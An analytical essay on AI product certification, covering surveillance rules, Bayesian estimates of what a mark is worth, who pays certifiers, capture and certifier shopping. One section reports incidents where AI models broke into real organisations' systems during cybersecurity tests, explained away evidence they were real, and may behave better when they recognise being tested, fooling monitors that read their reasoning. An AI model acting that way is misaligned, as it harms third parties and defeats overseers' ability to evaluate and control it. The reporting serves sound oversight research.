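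A UL certificate lasts three years. UL Solutions schedules a surveillance check every year, for a separate fee, and can withdraw the certificate if the customer fails it. The customer must tell UL about any change to the product, or the certificate stops being valid. UL then decides whether the change calls for another assessment. When UL revises its requirements, it can also set a date for customers to stop using their certificates.

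These rules are strict, but they depend on the seller to report changes. A kettle maker might redesign a product once in three years, whereas the developer of an AI agent might change it every week. If developers followed the rule exactly, UL would receive notices constantly. But if they reported only the changes they considered important, some certificates would lapse without anyone noticing, and the logo would probably stay on the website.

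AIUC-1's quarterly tests reduce the time an undetected fault has to do damage. Between tests, the company must decide which changes need formal approval, name the person who approves them and test those changes internally. AIUC's examples of changes that need approval include a new model, the removal of a safeguard and any change that moves test results by 10% in either direction. AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board has a longer list of changes that should prompt at least a partial reassessment, including new threats, which can make an agent unsafe even if nobody has altered it. Connecticut's 2026 law has its own rule on reassessment after material changes.

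### Why certified procedures are not enough

Certifying a company's procedures can partly address the problem of updates, because good procedures can outlast a dozen versions of a product. ISO/IEC 42001 takes this approach. A company that records its changes and assigns someone to review them is probably more likely to notice when an update goes wrong.

A management-system certificate cannot show that any particular version of an AI product is safe. An auditor can confirm that a senior manager reviewed a risk assessment before each of a company's 12 releases last year without finding out whether any of them was safe.

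The rules for certifiers reflect this limit. India's accreditation board, NABCB, uses its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) for certifiers of AI management systems. The checklist draws on ISO/IEC 17021, a standard for bodies that certify management systems. The checklist's conditions include an enforceable contract covering all the client's sites within the certificate's scope. Bodies that certify products work to a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065.

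### A developer's tests that gave no warning

A developer can miss a serious fault in its own models, even though it usually has far more access to them than any outside certifier. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

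At first Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, which had repeatedly described the systems they were attacking as simulated. In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and said it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements. On closer study, it found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic wrote that "our pre-release auditing did not warn us" that the models had problems this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope.

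The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, whose history shows how little a general safety test may reveal. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model, one with early forms of training meant to teach it to respect boundaries and one without. The version without this training did slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, which look for unwanted behaviour, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because staff found it much more usable. The company now considers leaving out the training a mistake and says this probably contributed to the model's behaviour. A certifier using the same tests would have had little reason to fail one version and pass the other.

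Anthropic built a test that did separate its models, but only after the incidents had caused harm and shown the company what to look for. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautions that these rates are probably too high, because the test is designed to provoke bad behaviour, and that it doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in real use. The comparison between models is more informative than the percentages.

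The incidents do not show that every product built on these models was unsafe. The models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products. Anthropic found that the safeguards on one of those products, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it had disclosed in July. A certificate for a customer-service agent built on Mythos 5 could have been accurate, but it would have been no use to the organisations whose systems the models broke into, because the break-ins happened during testing and not in a product a customer had bought.

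Some models can also recognise when someone is testing them, and Anthropic warns that they may then behave better, which would make the test result too favourable. Brinsa reports a disagreement about this over a separate incident. When researchers replayed an attack, newer Claude models repeated it far less often than Mythos 5. Anthropic doubted that awareness of the test explained the improvement, but the UK's AI Security Institute thought the cause was unclear because the newer models mention being evaluated much more often. A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in real use. In Anthropic's re-creations, every model that did severe harm had described its surroundings as fake in some way, so the same model might have been more careful with systems it believed were real.

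### How many marked products are safe

Bayes' rule, which shows how to update a probability after new evidence, gives a rough idea of what a pass is worth. Suppose 60% of the products submitted for a mark are safe. Safe products pass 90% of the time and unsafe ones pass 30% of the time. The share of marked products that are safe is then

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.82.

If unsafe products start passing 60% of the time, the share of certified products that are safe falls to 69%, although the safe products are as good as before and the logo looks the same. The pass rate could rise because developers tuned unsafe products to the test or found a lenient certifier, or because the models became better at recognising a test.

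| How often unsafe products pass | Safe products marked, per 100 applicants | Unsafe products marked, per 100 applicants | Share of marked products that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54 | 12 | 82% |
| 60% | 54 | 24 | 69% |
| 90% | 54 | 36 | 60% |

In the last row the mark tells a buyer nothing, because 60% of the applicants were safe to begin with.

Updates have a similar effect. If each month's update had a 2% chance of making a safe product unsafe and never made an unsafe one safe, about 78% of the safe products in the first row would still be safe after a year without another test. The share of marked products that are safe would fall from 82% to 64%.

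Retesting every three months would help only a little. By the first retest, the share of certified products that are safe has fallen to 77%. Suppose the test again misses the 12 unsafe products it missed before, but catches 70% of those that have since become unsafe and passes all the safe ones. The share then rises to about 80%. Repeating the test catches new faults of the kind it can detect, but the 12 original false passes remain until someone uses a different test.

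### Deeper audits

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show outsiders how much confidence to place in an audit of a company developing the most capable AI systems. At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The paper considers AAL-1 the best of current practice and recommends it as a starting point for all such developers. AAL-2 requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a wider look at risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

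Higher levels need deeper access, which could include a model's internal workings, its training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff, depending on the audit. To protect trade secrets, a company could show its most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. UL's document review would presumably rank near the bottom of such a scale, and printing the level on a certificate would show buyers this. The paper's many co-authors include people from both UL Solutions and AIUC, although according to the paper, being listed does not mean endorsing every claim.

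Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, because harm can arise before a model reaches any customer, as it did in Anthropic's tests. They propose occasional deep reviews of slow-changing things such as safety culture, extra reviews after a new release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of what changes fastest. Each finding would list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one no longer held. That would suit AI much better than a fixed three-year term, but the paper is about a few very large developers, and a small company selling a booking agent might not be able to afford it.

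For now, deep access depends on the developer's consent. Anthropic signed an agreement to give METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to its transcripts and staff to investigate the four incidents. But Brinsa, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the UK's AI Security Institute access.

### Evidence from products in use

Papakonstantinou and colleagues, writing for the Digital Trust Council in July 2026, argue that certifiers should look beyond tests. They distinguish outputs, such as a model's scores and refusal rates under controlled conditions, from outcomes, which are the effects on people and institutions once the system is in use. They point out that car buyers rely on production tests, but that people also track what happens after a car model reaches the road. Aviation has mandatory incident reporting, and medicines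 are monitored for side effects. In high-stakes uses, they would ask for evidence both that an AI system avoids harm and that it does good.

Certifying outcomes would measure what buyers ultimately care about, and would eventually expose a model that behaves well only during tests. But a new product has no outcomes to certify, so someone has to use it before anyone knows whether it deserves the mark. Rare harms also take a lot of use to detect. To be 95% confident that fewer than one customer in 1,000 suffers a serious incident in a year, a certifier would need to follow about 3,000 customers for a year and find no serious incidents. By then the developer may have replaced the model several times, so the record would describe an earlier version.

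Someone also has to notice the harm, which can require a very large search. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident. The company then scanned roughly 481 million, of which 9.2 million needed a second look. Few certifiers could search on that scale for every product they mark. The type of record also matters. AIUC recommends relying on logs of what an agent did instead of the agent's own explanations, and Anthropic's experience supports this. One of the company's monitoring systems flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when the model's reasoning was removed, but only about 1% when the system could read that reasoning, which described the environment as simulated.

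Evidence from use therefore seems better suited to renewing a certificate than to granting the first one. UL Solutions already requires its customers to keep a record of complaints and to tell UL if they learn that a product could create a substantial hazard. AIUC wants financial companies to classify incidents and near misses in the same way, which would make it easier to compare products' records.

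### What a narrow certificate can still tell buyers

Certifiers make fairly modest claims. Slone said that a UL certificate covers a specific version and use at one point in time, and does not mean that the technology is free of risk. UL's terms go further and prohibit customers from implying in their advertising that UL is "endorsing or certifying the Product or warranting or guaranteeing any aspect" of it, even though the service is certification. The terms also limit UL's liability to what the customer paid.

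A narrow certificate can still be useful. In the Bayes example, even when unsafe products pass 60% of the time, 69% of marked products are safe, compared with 27% of the products that failed. A certifier can help a company choose an agent to handle refunds without proving that the agent is safe in every setting. For example, it can establish that an outside tester tried 500 times last month to obtain unauthorised refunds from the version now on sale, under the spending limit the company plans to use, and failed every time.

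To use such a result, the buyer needs to know which version the certifier examined, what the agent was allowed to do, when the test took place, what problems remain and which changes would require a new test. AIUC recommends that financial companies record much the same details for every important AI system. A badge has no room for these details, so a buyer who sees one on a seller's website should ask for the assessment report.

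## Who pays the certifier

An accurate test is little use to buyers if the certifier has a reason to overlook the result. For most AI marks, the company being assessed pays the certifier and often chooses it too, an arrangement known as *seller pays*. The certifier's income then comes from companies it may have to fail, not from the people who rely on the mark.

### Five possible payers

If buyers paid instead, the certifier would answer to the people who use its results. But few buyers have enough at stake to pay alone. Suppose a test costs $50,000 and would save each of 100 companies $2,000 by helping it avoid a bad AI agent. Together they would save $200,000, but none would spend $50,000 to save $2,000, and each would rather another company paid and published the result.

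An insurer that covers the damage done by an AI product has more reason to pay for certification, because it can lose money if an unsafe product passes. But it gains nothing by looking for harms its policies exclude, and rival insurers can use any results it publishes.

Governments and charities can pay for tests that protect people who never buy the product. However, officials and foundations seldom suffer the consequences themselves if they choose a careless certifier, and governments may prefer some results to others. Mandel (2020), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, warns that agencies might hesitate to downgrade a government's debt if that government decided which agencies could operate. A government promoting its own AI industry could put similar pressure on certifiers. A charity that takes no money from developers still needs them to grant access, which gives developers some influence over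 the charity.

| Who pays | Who usually chooses the certifier | Who loses from a false pass | Who can free-ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | The seller | Buyers and outsiders, and the certifier if people find out | Careless sellers, on the reputation that careful ones give the mark |
| Buyer | The buyer | The buyer and outsiders | Other buyers |
| Insurer | The insurer | The insurer, and anyone its policies don't cover | Rival insurers |
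| Government | A public agency | Buyers and outsiders | Sellers and buyers, at taxpayers' expense |
| Philanthropy | The funder | Buyers and outsiders | Sellers, buyers and governments |

### Why a certifier might refuse a bribe

Economists call it *capture* when a seller uses money or favours to get a certifier to report what the seller wants. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, works out when a certifier would refuse. In the model, a new seller arrives in each period with a product whose quality only the seller knows. Buyers discover the quality after using the product, and if they catch the certifier in a lie, they never trust it again. The certifier must therefore weigh a bribe now against all its future income.

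In the earlier example of a profit-seeking certifier, safety scores run from 0 to 10 and testing costs nothing. At a fee of 2.5, sellers with scores above 5 apply, and the certifier earns an average of 1.25 per product on the market. A seller with a score of 0 could charge 2.5 without a certificate and 10 with a false one, so it would pay a bribe of up to 7.5. If the certifier gets only half the value of a bribe because the seller has to disguise it, for example as a consultancy contract, the bribe is worth 3.75 to the certifier. The certifier will refuse it only if its future income from honest certification is worth at least that much today.

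In symbols, the certifier stays honest if

*λb* ≤ *δπ*/(1 − *δ*)

where *b* is the largest bribe, *λ* is the share of its value that reaches the certifier, *π* is the certifier's average honest profit per period, and *δ* is what one unit of next period's income is worth today. A certifier that expects to close soon, or badly needs cash now, has a low *δ*.

| Market | Honest profit per period (*π*) | Value of the bribe to the certifier (*λb*) | Lowest *δ* at which the certifier stays honest |
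|---|---|---|---|
| One certifier, fee of 2.5 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| One certifier, fee of 1 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 0.85 |
| Two certifiers sharing the work, fee of 2.5 | 0.625 each | 3.75 | 0.86 |

A certifier that charges low fees is easier to bribe because it has less future income to lose. A certifier that shares the market is also easier to bribe, since it expects fewer future customers but can collect just as large a bribe from any one of them. Strausz concludes that high fees and few certifiers favour honest certification. Honesty can even require a fee above the one that would maximise a monopolist's profit, though in this example raising the fee from 2.5 to 2.9 makes almost no difference. An outside certifier can be more believable than a seller vouching for itself because it would be risking the income from many sellers for a bribe from one.

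Capture can also happen when a certifier skips work to save money, even if nobody has asked for a false report. Strausz mentions a German laboratory that carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE (mad cow disease), mainly to cut costs. In January 2002 the government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle.

For AI, the weakest assumption is that buyers quickly discover every false certificate. If they discovered only one in ten, a dishonest certifier would risk roughly a tenth of its future income. In the first row of the table, that income would have to be worth 37.5 instead of 3.75 to keep the certifier honest. Since serious AI failures can be rare or hidden, reputation may be a weak safeguard even for a certifier with high fees and no rivals.

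*Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013), which extends Strausz's work, finds that less detailed certificates can reduce the threat of capture. If the certifier in the example gave every product above 5 the same pass, that pass would be worth 7.5 to buyers, compared with 10 for a perfect score, so a bad seller would pay less for a false pass than for a false perfect score.

Regulators often try to prevent capture by limiting what else a certifier can sell. After the accounting firm Andersen approved false accounts at the energy company Enron, the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 separated auditing from consultancy. Similarly, certifiers of AI management systems may not give clients company-specific advice, a rule NABCB includes in its checklist. Strausz warns that such bans can backfire, because the fear of losing consultancy income can discourage an auditor from cheating. But consultancy contracts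 are also a convenient way to disguise bribes, so a ban could still do more good than harm.

### The case for letting sellers pay

In *Certification and Market Transparency*, Stahl and Strausz (2017) compare payment by sellers with payment by buyers and find, surprisingly, that buyers learn more when sellers pay. In their main model, a product is either good or bad and only the seller knows which.

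If the seller pays, the owner of a good product buys a certificate and charges a high price. The owner of a bad product doesn't apply, and buyers can infer from the missing certificate that the product is bad. So they learn the quality of both products, although the certifier tests only one.

If the buyer pays, you can't infer anything about the product from a missing certificate, because the buyer chose not to test it. Some owners of bad products will therefore charge the price of a good one and hope that nobody checks. If buyers always checked, no owner of a bad product would overcharge, and the checks would be a waste of money. So buyers check only some of the time and sometimes overpay. The certifier sells more checks when buyers are unsure, and Stahl and Strausz find that its most profitable fee is the one that leaves the market least transparent.

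All of this assumes that the certifier reports the truth. Stahl and Strausz deliberately leave out bribery, and they accept that it could be better for buyers to pay if capture were significantly worse when sellers pay. The advantage of having sellers pay also depends on buyers being suspicious of products without a certificate. Few AI products have a certificate yet, so not having one is weak evidence that anything is wrong.

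Having buyers pay can also be better for society if a subsidy keeps the price of a check well below its cost. Stahl and Strausz apply this to consumer organisations such as Consumer Reports in the US, Which? in Britain and Stiftung Warentest in Germany. Stiftung Warentest used to order test products directly from manufacturers, but it found that they were manipulating the products and now buys from ordinary shops. An AI certifier could similarly test through a normal customer account, although this would not reveal the developer's internal controls.

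### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on whether payment by sellers corrupts auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to change how auditors were hired and paid.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to get an audit every year from a private auditor, whom the plants chose and paid. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution and sent a report to the regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. So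 many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The study covered all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a new system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers chose an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to use it.
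- **A fixed fee from a central fund.** Auditors received 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

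The researchers also ran back-checks at some of the plants in the old system. For soot and other airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, most of them just under it. The back-checks found 59% of plants over the limit. Across all the pollutants in the study, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant as within the limit.

The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the new system.

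Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between plants). The fall was mostly in water pollution and was concentrated in the dirtiest plants, which faced by far the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. The average fall depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

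Making audits more honest led some plants to pollute less, but mainly those for which a bad report was expensive. An honest AI certifier would probably have little effect on safety if sellers lost nothing by failing certification.

The researchers tested the changes as a bundle, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Pay for accuracy may have mattered, because the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system jumped when that pay began. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, for example, an auditor could collect a higher fee and still invent the readings.

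Back-checks would probably be the easiest part to copy for AI. A second tester could repeat a sample of tests on the same version of a product within days, if the developer kept that version available. The scheme owner could also assign certifiers at random and pay them from a common fund of sellers' fees, so the system would not need public money.

But Gujarat's plants could not legally avoid an audit, whereas an AI company that dislikes its assigned certifier can apply for a different mark or go without one. Pollution is also much easier to measure than AI safety. Back-checks can expose a dishonest or lazy certifier, but they can't make up for a poor test because they only repeat it.

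### Who should pay for bond ratings

Credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, originally charged investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compare Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The rise averaged about a fifth of a rating category and saved a borrower roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices, according to Jiang and colleagues. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, which suggests that charging issuers influenced its judgement.

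Higher ratings may still be accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studies the same period and finds that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. It attributes this to issuers sharing more private information with an agency they have hired. The two studies can both be right, because an agency can learn more about a client and still favour it. AI certifiers face the same trade-off, since a thorough audit needs the developer's cooperation.

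Payment by investors can also bias ratings. Mandel points out that investors want cautious ratings when they are about to buy a bond, because these lower its price, but slow downgrades once they own it. In an experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), graduate business students acting as rating analysts gave a company higher ratings when an important client stood to gain from its success, and lower ratings when the client had bet against it. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated.

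Students are not professional analysts, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission found a related problem at Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors. In 2013 the commission sanctioned Egan-Jones for falsely declaring that it did not know whether clients stood to gain or lose from particular securities. In at least three cases, the agency's founder and main analyst had received that information. Buyers of AI products could have similar motives. A company that has already built its customer service around an AI agent may not want a certifier to fail that agent.

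Mandel also defends issuer payment with less convincing evidence from the 2008 financial crisis. Among mortgage-backed securities rated in 2006, those with higher ratings did default less often over the next ten years. But 22% of the top-rated residential ones defaulted, compared with 82% of those below investment grade. The agencies ranked the securities in the right order but rated the best ones far too generously. A safety mark with a similar fault would mislead buyers, who take a pass to mean that a product is safe enough, not just safer than the ones that failed.

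Changing who pays may also help little if the certifier lacks skill. In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) examines S&P's ratings after the market for new subprime mortgage securities collapsed in 2007. By then, S&P could earn almost no new fees in that market from generous ratings. Yet in April 2008 it gave investment-grade ratings to a third of the 292 subprime bonds that analysts at the bank UBS expected to lose money. Lucas concludes that S&P had become bad at judging credit after decades of not needing to be good at it. S&P might also have been reluctant to admit its earlier mistakes, which would be a problem of motive rather than skill. Still, an AI certifier with no conflict of interest could easily pass unsafe agents because it did not know how to test them.

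For similar reasons, Mandel opposes assigning rating agencies at random, since an agency that gets work regardless of its performance has little reason to do it well. Gujarat's back-checks and accuracy pay were meant to solve that problem. They would be harder to use for bond ratings, which can take years to prove wrong. AI safety tests probably fall in between, because a second tester can quickly repeat a test but may wait a long time to see how a product performs in use.

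### Does selling insurance keep AIUC honest?

AIUC's critics object that it runs nearly the whole AIUC-1 scheme and also sells insurance to the companies it certifies. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* reports that the security researcher Zack Korman has argued that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. For instance, a tougher test could leave AIUC with fewer certified companies and therefore fewer potential insurance customers.

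The outside audit firms are a partial check on AIUC. Sensiba, one of these firms, lists five others: Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind. But the company seeking the certificate picks its auditor, so the firms compete for repeat business, and they also need AIUC's approval to take part.

AIUC's investors are another possible source of conflict of interest. Goldman reports that they include Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, where AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, used to work. These ties are much weaker than a fee from the company being assessed, but buyers would want to know about them if AIUC certified an Anthropic product.

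AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused damage. The strength of this reply depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) says, citing unnamed media reports, that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. By this account, AIUC designs and prices the policies, a partner such as the insurer Beazley pays the claims, and AIUC earns a commission, which may include a bonus if claims are low. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it has a commercial interest in this market.

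If Mindgard is right, AIUC has much less at stake than its reply suggests. Suppose its bonus is a fifth of the insurer's profit on the policies. A false pass that leads to a $1 million claim would cost AIUC at most $200,000 and the insurer the rest. If other claims had already wiped out the insurer's profit, AIUC would have no bonus to lose, and it would still keep its ordinary commission and whatever it had earned from the certificate. The real terms may differ, but a commission of this kind leaves most of the loss with the insurer.

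AIUC could lose more in the long run, because an insurer that kept paying claims on wrongly certified agents could raise its prices or end the partnership. The insurer also has good reason to check AIUC's work. But this protection covers only insured agents. Insurance is bought separately from certification, so a false pass for an uninsured agent would not lead to a claim. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs was the first to obtain a policy backed by AIUC-1, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. AIUC could make its reply more convincing by publishing how many certified agents are insured and what share of the claims it bears.

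### California's proposed rule on fees

California's SB 813 would have let an independent verification organization charge a market-rate fee to the company it assessed, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that the bill failed and that similar proposals are likely to return. Such a rule would prevent a company from paying a bonus for passing, but the verifier would still have a reason to please a company that might hire it again.

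Suppose an IVO charges $200,000 a year whether the client passes or fails, and a satisfied client usually stays for five years. If the IVO fails a client in the first year and the client leaves, the IVO loses $800,000 in later fees. Its income therefore still depends on the results of its assessments.

A market-rate fee may also be too low to pay for good work. In Gujarat, it didn't cover a proper audit. And unless another rule prevents it, a client could reward a lenient IVO with other contracts.

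AI Frontiers makes a similar objection to several American IVO proposals, including the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It recommends compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would risk their own money when they assess AI developers.

A less drastic option would be to let developers keep paying the IVO but not choose it. The state could assign an IVO for a fixed term, prevent the developer from dismissing it early and have someone else repeat a sample of its tests. A term of several years might suit AI, since Duflo and colleagues suggest that longer assignments may be better where an auditor needs time to learn about a client. A term limit for auditors would not be enough by itself, because Gujarat already had one when its auditors were filing false reports.

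### Making certifiers liable

Courts can also make a false pass expensive for the certifier. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants, for the compulsory CE mark. In 2010 French authorities discovered that PIP had been using unapproved industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland had announced its inspections in advance. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers in its position had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants, but had to act on signs of a problem. A Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. However, *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market*, by Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston, finds that greater liability for certifiers can reduce outsiders' trust when companies need a certificate almost regardless of its price. In its model, holding the certified company liable for its own false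 statements strongly deters them and increases trust.

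## Competition between certifiers and falling standards

A certifier that takes no bribes can still lose clients to a rival that passes more products. Sellers choose where to apply, so they can pick the certifier most likely to grant the mark, or show only the favourable results. Both practices are called *certifier shopping*.

### Relaxing the standard to win clients

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a market in which bond issuers pay the rating agencies. Each investment is equally likely to be good or bad. An agency announces its fee, runs an imperfect test and shows the issuer the rating it proposes. The issuer pays only if it wants that rating published. Some investors take the resulting conflict of interest into account. Others take ratings at face value, perhaps because they manage pension funds and their pay barely depends on how the investments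 perform.

An agency with a bad test result can report it and probably lose the fee, or give a good rating and risk its reputation. In simplified form, it inflates the rating if

*F* > *qhR*

where *F* is the fee, *q* is the chance that the bad result is correct, *h* is the chance that a bad product fails publicly, and *R* is what the agency loses if that happens. Take a fee of 2, a test that is right 90% of the time and a reputation worth 20. If a bad product has a 10% chance of failing publicly, the expected loss is 1.8 and the agency inflates. At 20%, the expected loss is 3.6 and it stays honest.

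Bolton and colleagues conclude that ratings inflation is most likely in a boom, when more investors are trusting and fewer failures come to light. They cite evidence that ratings of mortgage-backed securities were least accurate at the peak of the American housing boom. AI certifiers could face similar conditions while companies are rushing to adopt agents and few certified agents have failed.

Credit rating agencies in the model also inflate ratings more for important clients. In a sample of subprime mortgage deals that the US Securities and Exchange Commission examined, 12 arrangers brought in 80% of the business. A certifier that specialised in the most capable AI models would depend on even fewer clients.

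A monopoly agency faces all of these temptations too, but in this model a second agency also lets issuers shop for ratings. Investors could learn more from two ratings than from one, but issuers buy only the favourable ones, and in a broad range of cases investors and issuers together are worse off than with a single agency. When Bolton and colleagues extend the model to two periods, so that an agency's reputation depends on its future business, the monopoly always does better.

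### Shopping among honest certifiers

Companies that shop among certifiers can mislead buyers even if no certifier relaxes its standards. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp assume that every rating agency truthfully reports what it finds. The agencies' findings differ by chance, and issuers publish the best one. Issuers gain little by shopping when an asset is simple, because the agencies nearly agree, but complex assets produce more disagreement, so the best of several honest ratings can be far too high. AI agents are more like complex assets, because two competent testers may try quite different attacks on the same agent.

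Suppose an unsafe product has a 20% chance of passing any one certifier's test, and that the results are independent. Its chance of passing at least one of five tests is

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 0.67.

The table shows how this works in a market where 60% of products are safe and each test passes 90% of the safe ones. Every seller applies to the same number of certifiers and displays any pass it gets.

| Certifiers tried | Safe products with at least one pass | Unsafe products with at least one pass | Share of marked products that are safe |
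|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 87% |
| 2 | 99% | 36% | 80% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 49% | 75% |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 67% | 69% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 89% | 63% |

When sellers that fail one certifier's test can try another, some safe products that were wrongly failed get a mark. But with five certifiers, almost a third of marked products are unsafe, even though each certifier is as accurate as before. Buyers who understand this will trust all marks less, including those of sellers that passed at the only certifier they tried.

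Real tests are not fully independent, because certifiers often look for the same faults. If half of unsafe products had a fault that every certifier would catch, and the other half passed each test 40% of the time, the average pass rate would still be 20%. An unsafe product would then have a 46% chance of passing at least one of five tests.

Whether sellers shop around for a certifier also depends on how certifiers charge. A seller with a 20% chance of winning a mark worth 9 can expect 1.8 from each application, so it won't pay a fee of 2 in advance. If it pays the fee only when it likes the result, as bond issuers often do, each application is worth 1.4 on average, and a failed one uses only staff time.

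### Sellers that want a strict certifier

Sellers do not always choose the most lenient certifier, because a mark that buyers don't believe is worth little. In *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006), Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole find that sellers with weaker products choose stricter certifiers. A seller picks the most lenient certifier that will still persuade buyers, and a seller whose product buyers trust less to begin with needs a stricter one.

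Suppose buyers will buy a product only if they expect its safety score to be at least 5.

- A well-known developer's products range from 2 to 10, so buyers expect 6. It needs no certificate.
- A less trusted developer's products range from 0 to 8, so buyers expect 4. If it passes a certifier that rejects everything below 2, they expect 5.
- An unknown start-up's products range from 0 to 6, so buyers expect 3. It needs a certifier that rejects everything below 4, and has only a one-in-three chance of passing.

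For AI, this means a strict certifier could attract many start-ups while the largest developers choose an easier one. But the strict certifier can attract those start-ups only if buyers know which certifiers are strict.

A seller's choice of certifier also depends on whether certifiers publish rejections. In *Fear of Rejection?* (2013), Emmanuel Farhi, Lerner and Tirole study sellers that can try a demanding certifier first and fall back on an easier one. As Bolton and colleagues explain, this strategy can benefit the seller if the demanding certifier keeps failures secret and buyers can't tell that one occurred. Publishing failures could reduce this kind of shopping, but a seller unsure of its product might then go straight to the easier certifier.

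### Evidence from bond ratings and car inspections

*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, 2011) examines how Moody's and S&P's ratings changed as a third agency, Fitch, took business from them faster in some industries than in others. Fitch issued roughly one in ten corporate ratings in the late 1990s and about one in three a decade later. In industries where Fitch gained more market share, the two older agencies' ratings rose, matched bond yields less closely and predicted defaults less accurately.

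Fitch did not gain market share at random, however. Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang re-examined the question in 2015 and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings once they accounted for lasting differences between industries. So the bond evidence for a decline in standards is weaker than people often suppose.

Car inspections show more clearly what clients want. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel studied 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 private facilities in New York State for *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Facilities with more local competitors passed considerably more vehicles, which is partly explained by their greater risk of losing a customer whose car they failed. Passing a dirty car was illegal, but it pleased the owner, and other people breathed most of the pollution.

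The study compares facilities in different places without assigning competitors at random, so some of the gap could come from differences between neighbourhoods. But facilities lost customers who failed inspection, which points to a pressure to be lenient that AI certifiers would also face. State rules restricted what inspectors could charge, so leniency was one of the few ways to compete. AI certifiers can also cut prices, which might reduce the pressure for leniency or leave less money for testing.

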